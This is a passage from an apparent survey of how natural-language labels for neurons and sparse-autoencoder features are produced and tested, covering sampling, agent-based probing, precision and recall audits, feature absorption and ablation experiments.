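(1 − p)⁴⁰

If forty passages are drawn at random from those that make a unit fire, the chance that they all miss a pattern responsible for 30% of the firing is less than one in a million. The chance is 13% for a pattern responsible for 5% of the firing, and 45% for one responsible for 2%. Forty passages are therefore enough to find the main patterns a unit responds to, but not to reliably find the rare ones.

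The same calculation shows why purely random draws are a bad idea. If only 1% of the firing passages activate the unit strongly, a random sample of 40 will include none of them 67% of the time, and the explainer will miss what the unit responds to most. Taking a fixed number of passages from each level avoids this. It may be better to take fewer from the lowest level, or none, because the default labels in the image network suggest that activations close to zero often have no specific meaning. The choice of lower limit can also affect the label.

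A more varied sample is also harder to describe in one sentence, and all 40 passages still come from one corpus. A sample of Quora passages for neuron 221, however carefully chosen, would contain no scenes from novels in which a character reaches into a briefcase.

### Images that barely activate the unit

FALCON, a method for image networks, uses the images that activate a unit least as well as those that activate it most. According to *CoSy*, it crops the most activating images to the relevant regions and uses CLIP to compare the crops with captions from LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. It takes candidate concepts from the best-matching captions, then removes any concepts that it also extracts from the least activating images.

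In the earlier example of a bird on a branch, the top images might suggest "bird", "branch" and "leaves". If the images with low activations show branches and leaves without a bird, FALCON can remove those two words and keep "bird". This works only if the low images resemble the top ones. A unit that responds to birds will also have a low activation on a photograph of a kitchen, but that photograph contains neither a bird nor a branch, so it doesn't show which of the two the unit responds to.

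Removing concepts can also go wrong when a unit responds only when two things appear together. Hernandez and colleagues described a unit that fires on grass only when it is near animals. Pictures of empty lawns would barely activate the unit, so the procedure would remove "grass" and leave "animals", even though the unit fires on the grass.

FALCON therefore corrects one effect of looking only at top examples, that labels pick up whatever else is in the picture. It doesn't describe activations in the middle of the range, where a polysemantic unit may respond to something else. The low-activation images also depend on the probing dataset as much as the top ones do. If the dataset has no branches without birds, FALCON can't remove "branch" from the label. FALCON also labels only units that meet certain conditions. *CoSy* could evaluate it only on layers 2 to 4 of ResNet-18.

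### Agents that make their own images

If the dataset has no images of empty branches, one can generate some. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives this task to an agent that plans and runs a series of experiments. The agent is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. Atkinson and Feucht describe its small set of tools, which let it retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate new ones with Stable Diffusion, edit existing ones, and have another copy of GPT-4V describe images. The agent sees how strongly each new image activates the unit and can then plan the next test.

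For the bird on a branch, the agent might generate an empty branch and a bird on a lawn. If only the second picture activates the unit, the agent can then test other birds, aeroplanes or feathers. By contrast, Describe-and-Dissect generates pictures only once, to choose between finished labels, and GPT-4 followed a fixed procedure when it devised counterexamples for GPT-2's neurons.

The evaluation compared MAIA's descriptions with MILAN's and with those of people who had the same tools. For each of the three descriptions of a unit, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 then read one description at a time and picked, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely. If the description is good, images made from the first seven should activate the unit strongly, and images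 made from the other seven should activate it weakly.

Pooling the prompts makes this test stricter. If a unit fires on dogs and cars and one description mentions only dogs, car prompts from another description may be among the dog description's seven least likely prompts, where their high activations count against that description. But if all three descriptions miss the cars, no prompt will include a car. The test also favours MAIA over MILAN somewhat, because MAIA had already refined its descriptions on generated images.

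A second test used artificial units with known labels. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. A third test used a dog-breed classifier trained on Spawrious, a dataset with misleading backgrounds. MAIA looked for neurons that respond to one breed in any setting, and a simple classifier using only these neurons did better on the test images than one using all the neurons. This is useful evidence about dataset dependence, because MAIA had to pick neurons whose response didn't depend on the scenery in the training images.

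Later agents have kept the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments and replaces GPT-4V with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies a MAIA agent to the features of sparse autoencoders. The agent's instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per block of code, and it has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. With one block per round, that is at most about 75 tests per feature.

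Agents reduce the dependence on the dataset more than any of the other remedies, because they can test inputs that the dataset lacks. But they also make the label depend on the image generator, which limits what they can test, and a unit may respond differently to generated images than to photographs. The strongest activations still greatly influence where the search begins. In *AnyBottle*, the agent receives evidence from top-activating images before it runs its first experiment. If these show only cat faces, as they might for the InceptionV1 neuron that also responds to the fronts of cars, the agent has little reason to use one of its 75 tests on a car. Adding images that activate the unit less strongly, from more than one dataset, would be an easy way to suggest such tests.

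## Does a unit fire on all and only what its label names?

Better examples lead to better labels, but the finished label still needs to be tested. Someone who reads the label "lamp" expects the unit to fire on every lamp, which would give the label a precision of 1, and on nothing else, which would give it a recall of 1. In most direct tests, labels have fallen well short of 1 on at least one of these measures.

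### What an IoU of 0.04 means

In network dissection, a unit counts as a detector once its IoU with a concept exceeds 0.04. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds this threshold surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

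We can translate these numbers into precision and recall for the simplest case, where the concept covers as many pixels as the unit fires on. If a fraction s of those pixels overlap, precision and recall are both s, and

IoU = s / (2 − s)

An IoU of 0.30 then means s = 0.46, and an IoU of 0.04 means s = 0.08. A unit at the 0.04 cut-off would miss 92% of the concept, and 92% of its firing would fall outside the concept. This overlap is still about 15 times what chance would produce, so the label reflects a real but very loose association.

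There is a reasonable defence of the low figures. Network dissection makes every unit fire on 0.5% of the pixels, however common the concept is. If a concept covers a larger share q of the pixels, even a perfect detector can cover only part of it, so

IoU ≤ 0.5% / q

In the worked example of network dissection, lamps covered 2.25% of the pixels. The highest possible IoU was therefore 0.22 rather than 1, and the invented unit's 0.15 was about two thirds of that limit. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, as the sky might in outdoor photographs, can't reach an IoU of 0.04.

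The coarse activation maps also lower the IoU. If a map has 14 positions across an image 224 pixels wide, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. If the unit marks a strip 16 pixels wide around a lamp post 4 pixels wide, the IoU is only 0.25, even when the strip is the same height as the post.

This shows that a good detector can have a low IoU, but not that units with a low IoU are good detectors. The fixed threshold also doesn't excuse low recall. If a concept covers more pixels than the unit fires on, all of the unit's firing could fall on the concept. Recall would therefore have been a fairer measure for common concepts. The airplane unit in VGG-16 supports the defence, since it picked out airplane photographs fairly well despite its low IoU, but it is only one unit.

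Freiesleben's point about unmatched concepts is weaker. Network dissection gives each unit only its best-matching name, so a concept that comes second for several units but first for none counts as unmatched. Even if few concepts are matched, that doesn't make the labels wrong for the units that do match a concept.

### An audit of GPT-4's best explanations

Coarse maps are not a problem in text, because a neuron has a separate activation for each token. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They treat an explanation as the name of a set of strings, so "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with paraphrases such as "the year before 2002". The explanation is right if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the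 set and on no others.

The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They built two sets of test sentences for each neuron:

- To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one.
- To measure recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the explanation.

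The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The average F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. F1 was 0 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons, so the explanations are clearly informative. But even among these explanations, the best-scoring 0.6%, the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the cases that the explanations cover. The simulation score did not reflect these errors because it uses only a few excerpts, which rarely contain the cases that would reveal them.

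The table shows errors of both kinds for three of the explanations.

| Explanation | Fires, as predicted | Doesn't fire, although the explanation fits | Fires, although the explanation doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery" | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" | "revamp the website" |
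| reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | "gave the doorknob a twist" |

Some of the errors follow a pattern. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires on internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and the days it misses have no "on" before them. It seems to respond partly to a grammatical construction, which the label leaves out.

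Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each word for "minor" with its opposite, the neuron fired about as strongly on "drastic" and "major" changes. An explanation about the size of changes would have fitted better. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with errors of this kind and found at least six in which the neuron fired on opposites. Most of the other errors involved text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

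The audit is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a weak response to Philadelphia counts as much as a strong one. Its precision test also gives rare words the same weight as common ones. The neuron for colour words fired on "vibrant shades of violet and pink" but missed "magenta", a mistake that would matter little in ordinary text because the word is rare. Weighting the test by how often words occur might give higher precision. Low recall is harder to explain this way, because the strings that test recall come from real text.

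Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons together match an explanation better than one. They selected the neurons whose explanations were most similar to it and trained a linear classifier on their activations. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons. These are the F1 scores:

| Number of neurons | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
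| Random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Using more neurons helps, but with 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations is hardly better than choosing them at random. Information about a concept appears to be spread over many neurons, including some whose explanations don't mention it.

Some explanations are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest, possibly because their scope is clearer. The researchers suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language,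 instead of English. The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas were exact in this way, but some made sense only to someone who also looked at the images.

### Testing labels on generated images

For image networks, written labels created a practical problem, since nobody has a collection of annotated photographs for every possible phrase. *CoSy* solves this by generating the images. The test has three steps:

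1. Give the label to an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion XL, and have it draw a set of pictures (50 in the published examples).
2. Record the unit's average activation on each of these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The main score is the *area under the curve* (AUC). If every generated image is paired with every control image, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more. Chance level is 0.5. Suppose the control images have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the generated ones 3 and 6. The 3 is higher than three of the four control activations and the 6 is higher than all four, so the AUC is 7/8, or about 0.88. A second score is the average activation for generated images minus the average for control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. In this example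 it is (4.5 − 2)/2.16, or about 1.2.

The researchers first checked the method on output units, whose correct label is the class name. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then scored the labels of 50 units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. INVERT, one of the methods compared, chooses the annotated class whose images the unit best separates from the other images.

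| Network and its training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage because it also uses the AUC to choose its labels. MILAN's labels do little better than random ones, and in one network they do worse. This may be partly because the generator has trouble drawing labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". The researchers reply that a label should be understandable enough to draw. That is fair for "similar patterns", but "white areas" could be exactly right for a unit that responds to white. Scores were also lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simple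 patterns that are hard to describe.

CoSy is good at detecting wrong labels but bad at detecting incomplete ones, because a high AUC is much better evidence that a unit fires on what its label names than that it fires on nothing else. For example, a unit that responds to both cats and cars might be labelled "cat". If 1% of the control photographs show cars, and all of them activate the unit more than the generated cats do, the AUC is still 0.99. A label that is too narrow, such as "Siamese cat", could score just as high.

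### Features that stay silent without a clear reason

Sparse autoencoders should reduce the number of units that respond to unrelated things, but their training also leads to feature absorption, where a feature does not fire on some of the cases its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem and traced its cause in *A is for Absorption*.

One study examined features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer can be checked for every token. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature appears to mean "starts with S". As a classifier for such words, it has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A more specific feature, for variants of the word "short", fires instead.

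The model can spell "short", and a linear classifier trained on the same activations detects that the word starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less able to identify the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" direction from it. For this word, the "short" feature therefore carried the first-letter information that the "starts with S" feature was expected to carry.

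The sparsity penalty explains this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the activations on the token "short" are s + t. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both at an activation of 1, which gives a penalty of 2α. If the second feature instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, that feature alone can reconstruct the activations with an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41α. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short".

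Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The unit for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. Its recall fell to 0.8 while its precision stayed at 1.

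They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't solve the problem. When few features were active per token, the first-letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones. Allowing more active features reduced the misses but made the first-letter features fire on more wrong words.

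Someone who reads a feature's top-activating examples can't notice absorption, because those examples leave out the cases where the feature should be active but isn't. This is a serious problem for monitoring, since a feature labelled "harmful requests" might fire on nearly all the examples a researcher thinks of and still miss one kind of harmful request. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent from the model.

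### Human annotations and paired images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, return to human annotations like those in Broden. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The annotated images were bird photographs labelled with detailed attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with objects. For each concept, they looked for the feature with the highest F1 score. They also tried joining up to three features with OR, in case the autoencoder had split one concept over several.

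Groups of features matched the concepts better than single features, but even the groups did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the image model's outputs. So the outputs contain information about these concepts that no small group of features captures well. The features may still be meaningful, since a feature could respond reliably to something that nobody annotated.

A good match can also be accidental. If striped bellies occur mostly in one species, a feature that detects that species will match "striped belly" well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. In one picture the bird has a plain belly, and in the other the same bird, in the same pose, has a striped one. For the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

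Their score measures how often the matched features switch on or off as they should when a picture is edited. Suppose the features matched to "striped belly" are active in 10% of the original pictures and 50% of the edited ones, while those matched to "plain belly" fall from 60% to 30%. The score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A feature that responds to the species would hardly react to the edit, so it would contribute about zero.

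The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per image, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better, up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then became much worse. In the everyday scenes, three of the four autoencoder designs responded worse to the edits in the largest dictionaries, although the matches kept improving or levelled off. A larger dictionary has more candidate features, so some will fit the annotations by chance, and even untrained autoencoders matched better as their size increased. An F1 score on photographs alone can therefore overstate how well a feature detects a concept.

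### Medical experts and 30 selected features

The most favourable result comes from medical search. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of medical questions and passages. A language model then wrote a label for each selected feature from texts that activate it and a few that don't. Five medical experts read 30 labels, each with one passage, and judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would fire. Half of the passages activated the feature. The experts' average judgement was right in 27 of the 30 cases, and all three errors were failures to predict that the feature would fire.

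That is an impressive result, but the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores in a dictionary of 3,072. They counted a passage as activating a feature only if that feature was among the passage's 20 strongest, which excluded many weaker activations. The sample is also small, so the true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

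An automated test covered a broader set of features, with a small language model as the judge. The correlation between its predictions and the features' firing was 0.44 on the collection used for training and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others, compared with 0.81 for the experts. Part of the gap probably comes from the weaker judge rather than the selection of features. The result of 27 out of 30 shows that some labels work very well for experts, but not that a typical label does.

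One of the researchers' examples shows the kind of error that the selection may hide. A user asks what laboratory tests to give newborns taking retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), and how often. One passage answers that they need tests of blood lipids and liver function at the start, after a month and then every three months. But it uses neither the word "laboratory" nor "monitoring", and the features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" are both inactive on it. The search ranked this passage 23rd, behind one about acne patients that repeats those words. The two features seem to depend on the wording more than their labels suggest.

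### Revising labels with counterexamples

If a label is wrong about some cases, one can look for those cases and rewrite the label. GPT-4 already did this for some GPT-2 neurons by inventing its own counterexamples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observe that explanations of features tend to be too broad and to leave out polysemanticity. They look for *close negatives*, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't make the feature fire.

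Close negatives are far more informative than random sentences. Suppose a feature labelled "days of the week" fires on "on Thursday" but not on "every Thursday". Most random sentences don't mention a day, so they can't show that the label is too broad. A sentence with "every Thursday" can, and the explainer can then add the missing condition.

Ma and colleagues also write explanations in a structured format made up of components, which should suit features that respond to several things. They report that this format and a tree-based explainer improved the explanations, and that testing with similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples from a language model to test features that supposedly represent reasoning. Such features may respond instead to cues that tend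 to accompany reasoning.

Close negatives show where a label is too broad, but finding where it is too narrow requires text that doesn't fit the label and still makes the unit fire. Similar sentences might reveal that the neuron for minor changes also fires on major ones, but they are unlikely to reveal that the neuron for days of the week fires on a sentence about Philadelphia. Catching cases like that takes a search through the unit's activations on a large and varied corpus, like the one in the audit of GPT-2.

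A revised label also needs a test on new examples, because an explainer can always add an exception for each counterexample it has seen. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for labels that pass tests with difficult negatives and counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Many labels probably fail the last requirement, since *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that the same explanation often fits many different features.

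Absorption limits how much revising a label can help. An explainer that finds the feature doesn't fire on "short" could change the label to "words that start with S, except 'short'". This would be more accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone predict other exceptions, because they depend on which other features the autoencoder happened to learn. Getting a feature that fires on every word starting with S would require changing the autoencoder.

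## Does a label say what the unit does for the network's output?

A label can have perfect precision and recall even if the unit it describes has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a unit in a scene classifier fires on all lamps and on nothing else, but all the weights from it to later layers are zero. "Lamp" is a correct input-based label, but deleting the unit wouldn't make the network any worse at recognising bedrooms.

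A unit may also affect the network's output in a way its label doesn't suggest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who read only the activating sentences would probably not expect this effect.

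To find out what a unit does, a researcher has to change its activation and see how the output changes. The results are easy to over-interpret. If either of two units is enough for the network to recognise a bedroom, removing one of them has no effect, even though the network uses both. If removing a unit makes the network perform much worse, the unit matters, but this supports the label only if the errors are the kind one would expect from the label.

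### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues removed units from VGG-16, the scene classifier with the airplane unit, by setting their output to zero without retraining the network. For each of the 365 kinds of scene, they measured how well the network could tell that scene from all the others, in a test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. Then they removed whole groups and tested the network on new images. These are the results for ski resorts:

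| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network relies almost entirely on about 20 units to recognise ski resorts. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the same kind of specialisation for single units. Removing one barely affects overall accuracy but sharply lowers accuracy on some classes, so a unit can wrongly seem dispensable if overall accuracy is the only measure.

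The four units most important for recognising ski resorts are labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". That is encouraging, but Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and read the labels afterwards. Many other labels, such as "sky" or "fence", would also have seemed reasonable for a ski resort. A stricter test would start from the label "snow" and predict which scenes the network recognises less accurately when the unit is removed. The researchers also report that units important to many scenes tend to have a higher IoU with their concept, but this is a correlation across units and doesn't test any particular label.

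### Removing trees from generated pictures

Bau and colleagues used labels to choose which units to remove from a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with "tree" and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, except that walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. In this case, the label correctly predicted which objects the removal would affect.

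Labels are more informative about the output in a generator, though, than in a classifier, whose units respond to a picture that already exists. A generator's unit is active before the picture is finished, and researchers compare its activation with the objects in the finished picture, so the label "tree" already describes something about the output. The label doesn't show whether the unit causes the trees or only accompanies them, but the removal does. Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also produce trees.

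Bau and colleagues also switched on 20 "door" units at chosen places in an image. This produced a door on a building, in a size and style that suited the location, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. "Door" is a fair label for what these units contribute, but the rest of the network determines whether a door appears.

### Copy-paste examples

Mu and Andreas changed the input rather than the units. They looked for units that strongly support a class but whose formula includes a concept irrelevant to that class, then edited pictures by hand to exploit this. One unit that supports the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed to "clean room". Another unit supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

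The same approach worked on sentence pairs. For the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as implied. Mu and Andreas then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" to activate the unit that responds to "nobody". The premise neither implies nor contradicts the new hypothesis, but the network classified it as a contradiction.

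These units are in the last hidden layer, so we can calculate a single unit's direct effect on the answer, which can be large in this network. The unit for words such as "sitting" and "sleeping" has a weight of 0.086 for "contradiction" and −0.083 for "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis). Its activation is about 30 in the printed examples. Compared with an activation of zero, this raises the score for contradiction relative to entailment by about 5.1 (30 × (0.086 + 0.083)), which multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by roughly 160 (e^5.1).

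The copy-paste examples do test the labels, because the edits were chosen from the formulas before anyone saw the results. They are less conclusive about the units, since pasting in an igloo changes the activations of many units at once. The blue water edit also worked on several other networks, which don't contain the labelled unit, and Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo edit worked only on the network they had labelled, which fits better with an explanation based on that network's own units. Because the examples are hand-picked, they show that some labels can predict errors, but not how often. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

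### Deleting units that respond to text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues describe a more practical test, using MILAN's labels to repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes of photographs, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the training images. The test images had a random class name, usually a wrong one. Accuracy was 58.8% on these images, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text.

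MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers deleted these units in order, starting with those that least affected the network's accuracy on ordinary images. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points. When they applied the same procedure to all units, regardless of label, the gain was less than one point.

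This experiment is better evidence for labels than the ski resort results, because the comparison separates the value of the label from the value of the ranking. However, the gain recovers less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text, and the researchers used misleading images to decide when to stop. Without such images, they could still gain 3.1 points.

In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues labelled every unit of an ImageNet classifier and deleted 2% of the units at a time, in an order based on the wording of their descriptions. Accuracy fell fastest when they first deleted units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly than with random deletion when they started with units whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". This may be partly because units with adjectives in their descriptions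 are most common in early layers, where damage can affect all later layers, while units with dissimilar words are more common in late layers.

### The ablation score

For language models, Bills and colleagues proposed a score that takes the output into account. They replaced a neuron's activations in GPT-2 with the ones simulated from its explanation, and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed. For comparison, they held the neuron at its average activation. The *ablation score* is

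1 − E[D(m_s, m)] / E[D(m_μ, m)]

m is GPT-2's prediction with the neuron's true activations, m_s is its prediction with the simulated ones, and m_μ is its prediction with the neuron fixed at its average. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the tokens of an excerpt. E averages over excerpts. If the average divergence from m is 0.002 with the simulated activations and 0.010 with the constant, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the constant scores 0.

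Bills and colleagues used the correlation instead of the ablation score because the two tend to rise together and the correlation doesn't require running GPT-2 again for every neuron. But the correlation makes explanations look better. Where it was 0.9, the ablation score averaged only about 0.6 on the mix of top-activating and random excerpts, and about 0.3 on random excerpts alone.

A high ablation score shows that an explanation predicts a neuron's activations well enough for GPT-2's output to change little when the predictions replace them. It doesn't show that the explanation describes what the neuron does for the output. An explanation that perfectly described what activates the business-and-war feature would score 1 without mentioning war. Dividing one change by the other also removes the size of the neuron's effect from the score. Changes of 0.00002 and 0.0001 give the same 0.8 as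 the earlier example, although this neuron has a hundredth of the effect.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests the causal claim more directly. Suppose GPT-4's explanation of a neuron is "years". Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "The year after Y is":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
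2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave the other neurons alone.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron tells the rest of the model which year to use, the answer should be 2001. If it is still 2024, the neuron doesn't have that role in this task.

In the actual audit of GPT-2 XL, they chose six concepts and two tasks for each. Here is one task per concept:

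| Concept in the explanation | Prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Locations | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Verbs | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Names of people | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
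| Plurals | The cats ran away because | they |

The test used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with 256 pairs for each task. The score is the share of pairs in which the answer follows the swapped activations.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron had this effect. They also swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to the whole layer. They chose the groups at random, by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked the neurons to the concept, or by how well the neurons' activations separated the concept's tokens from the other tokens in the prompts.

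The groups chosen by activation did far better than those chosen by explanation or at random. The groups chosen by explanation did about as well as the random ones, except for numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than the groups chosen by activation. Someone who used these explanations to decide which neurons to edit might therefore do just as well choosing at random.

### Is one neuron too small a target?

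If swapping a single neuron fails to change the model's answer, that is weak evidence against the neuron's label. The score counts only whether the answer changes, and each neuron is one of hundreds of thousands. If 200 neurons contribute equally to the model's preference for 2024 over 2001, swapping one of them produces only 0.5% of the shift needed to change the answer. The neuron then scores zero, even though it does what its label suggests. Measuring small changes in the probabilities of the two answers could detect such a contribution.

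This objection doesn't explain the results for groups. Swapping all the neurons in a layer affected every task, most strongly in the first layer, though in the middle and later layers several layers had to be swapped together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept (about 1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect. Suitable groups therefore exist, but the explanations mostly didn't identify them.

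Choosing neurons by their activations on the test prompts gave that method an advantage over the explanations, but this doesn't affect the comparison with random groups. Neurons grouped under one label may still have had different functions. Huang and colleagues point out that an early neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number, while a later one with the same label compares two numbers. Such differences would make the result less surprising, but they would also mean that the label leaves out what someone editing the network needs to know.

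### Labels written from a feature's effects

If labels written from inputs predict effects badly, one can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. VocabProj compares a feature's direction v with the directions that a language model uses to score each possible next token:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

The method applies LayerNorm, the rescaling that the model uses before its final step, to the feature's direction, then multiplies the result by W_U, a matrix with one row per token. This gives a vector w with one number per token. The feature makes tokens with high numbers more likely and tokens with low numbers less likely. In a toy model with two dimensions and no rescaling, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for a token "war" with the row (1, 2), and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for a token "cup" with the row (1, −1). GPT-4o mini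 then reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description of the feature.

TokenChange runs the model on 32 random texts, holds the feature at a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take far less compute than collecting top-activating examples. For all the features in one kind of layer in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers' estimates imply that VocabProj reduces compute by a factor of about 140 and TokenChange by a factor of about 390.

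They tested the labels in two ways, on features and neurons from four models:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
- For the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers held the feature at fixed values. They did the same with two random features. A judge read the label and had to pick the right set of texts out of the three, so guessing gives 33%.

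Labels from top-activating examples did better on the input test, and labels from effects did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three sources usually beat each method alone on both tests. For Gemma 2, the gain over the best single method was 6 to 10 points. However, the explanations that Choi and colleagues wrote for Llama's neurons remained best on the input test, probably because they had been selected from many candidates using a similar score.

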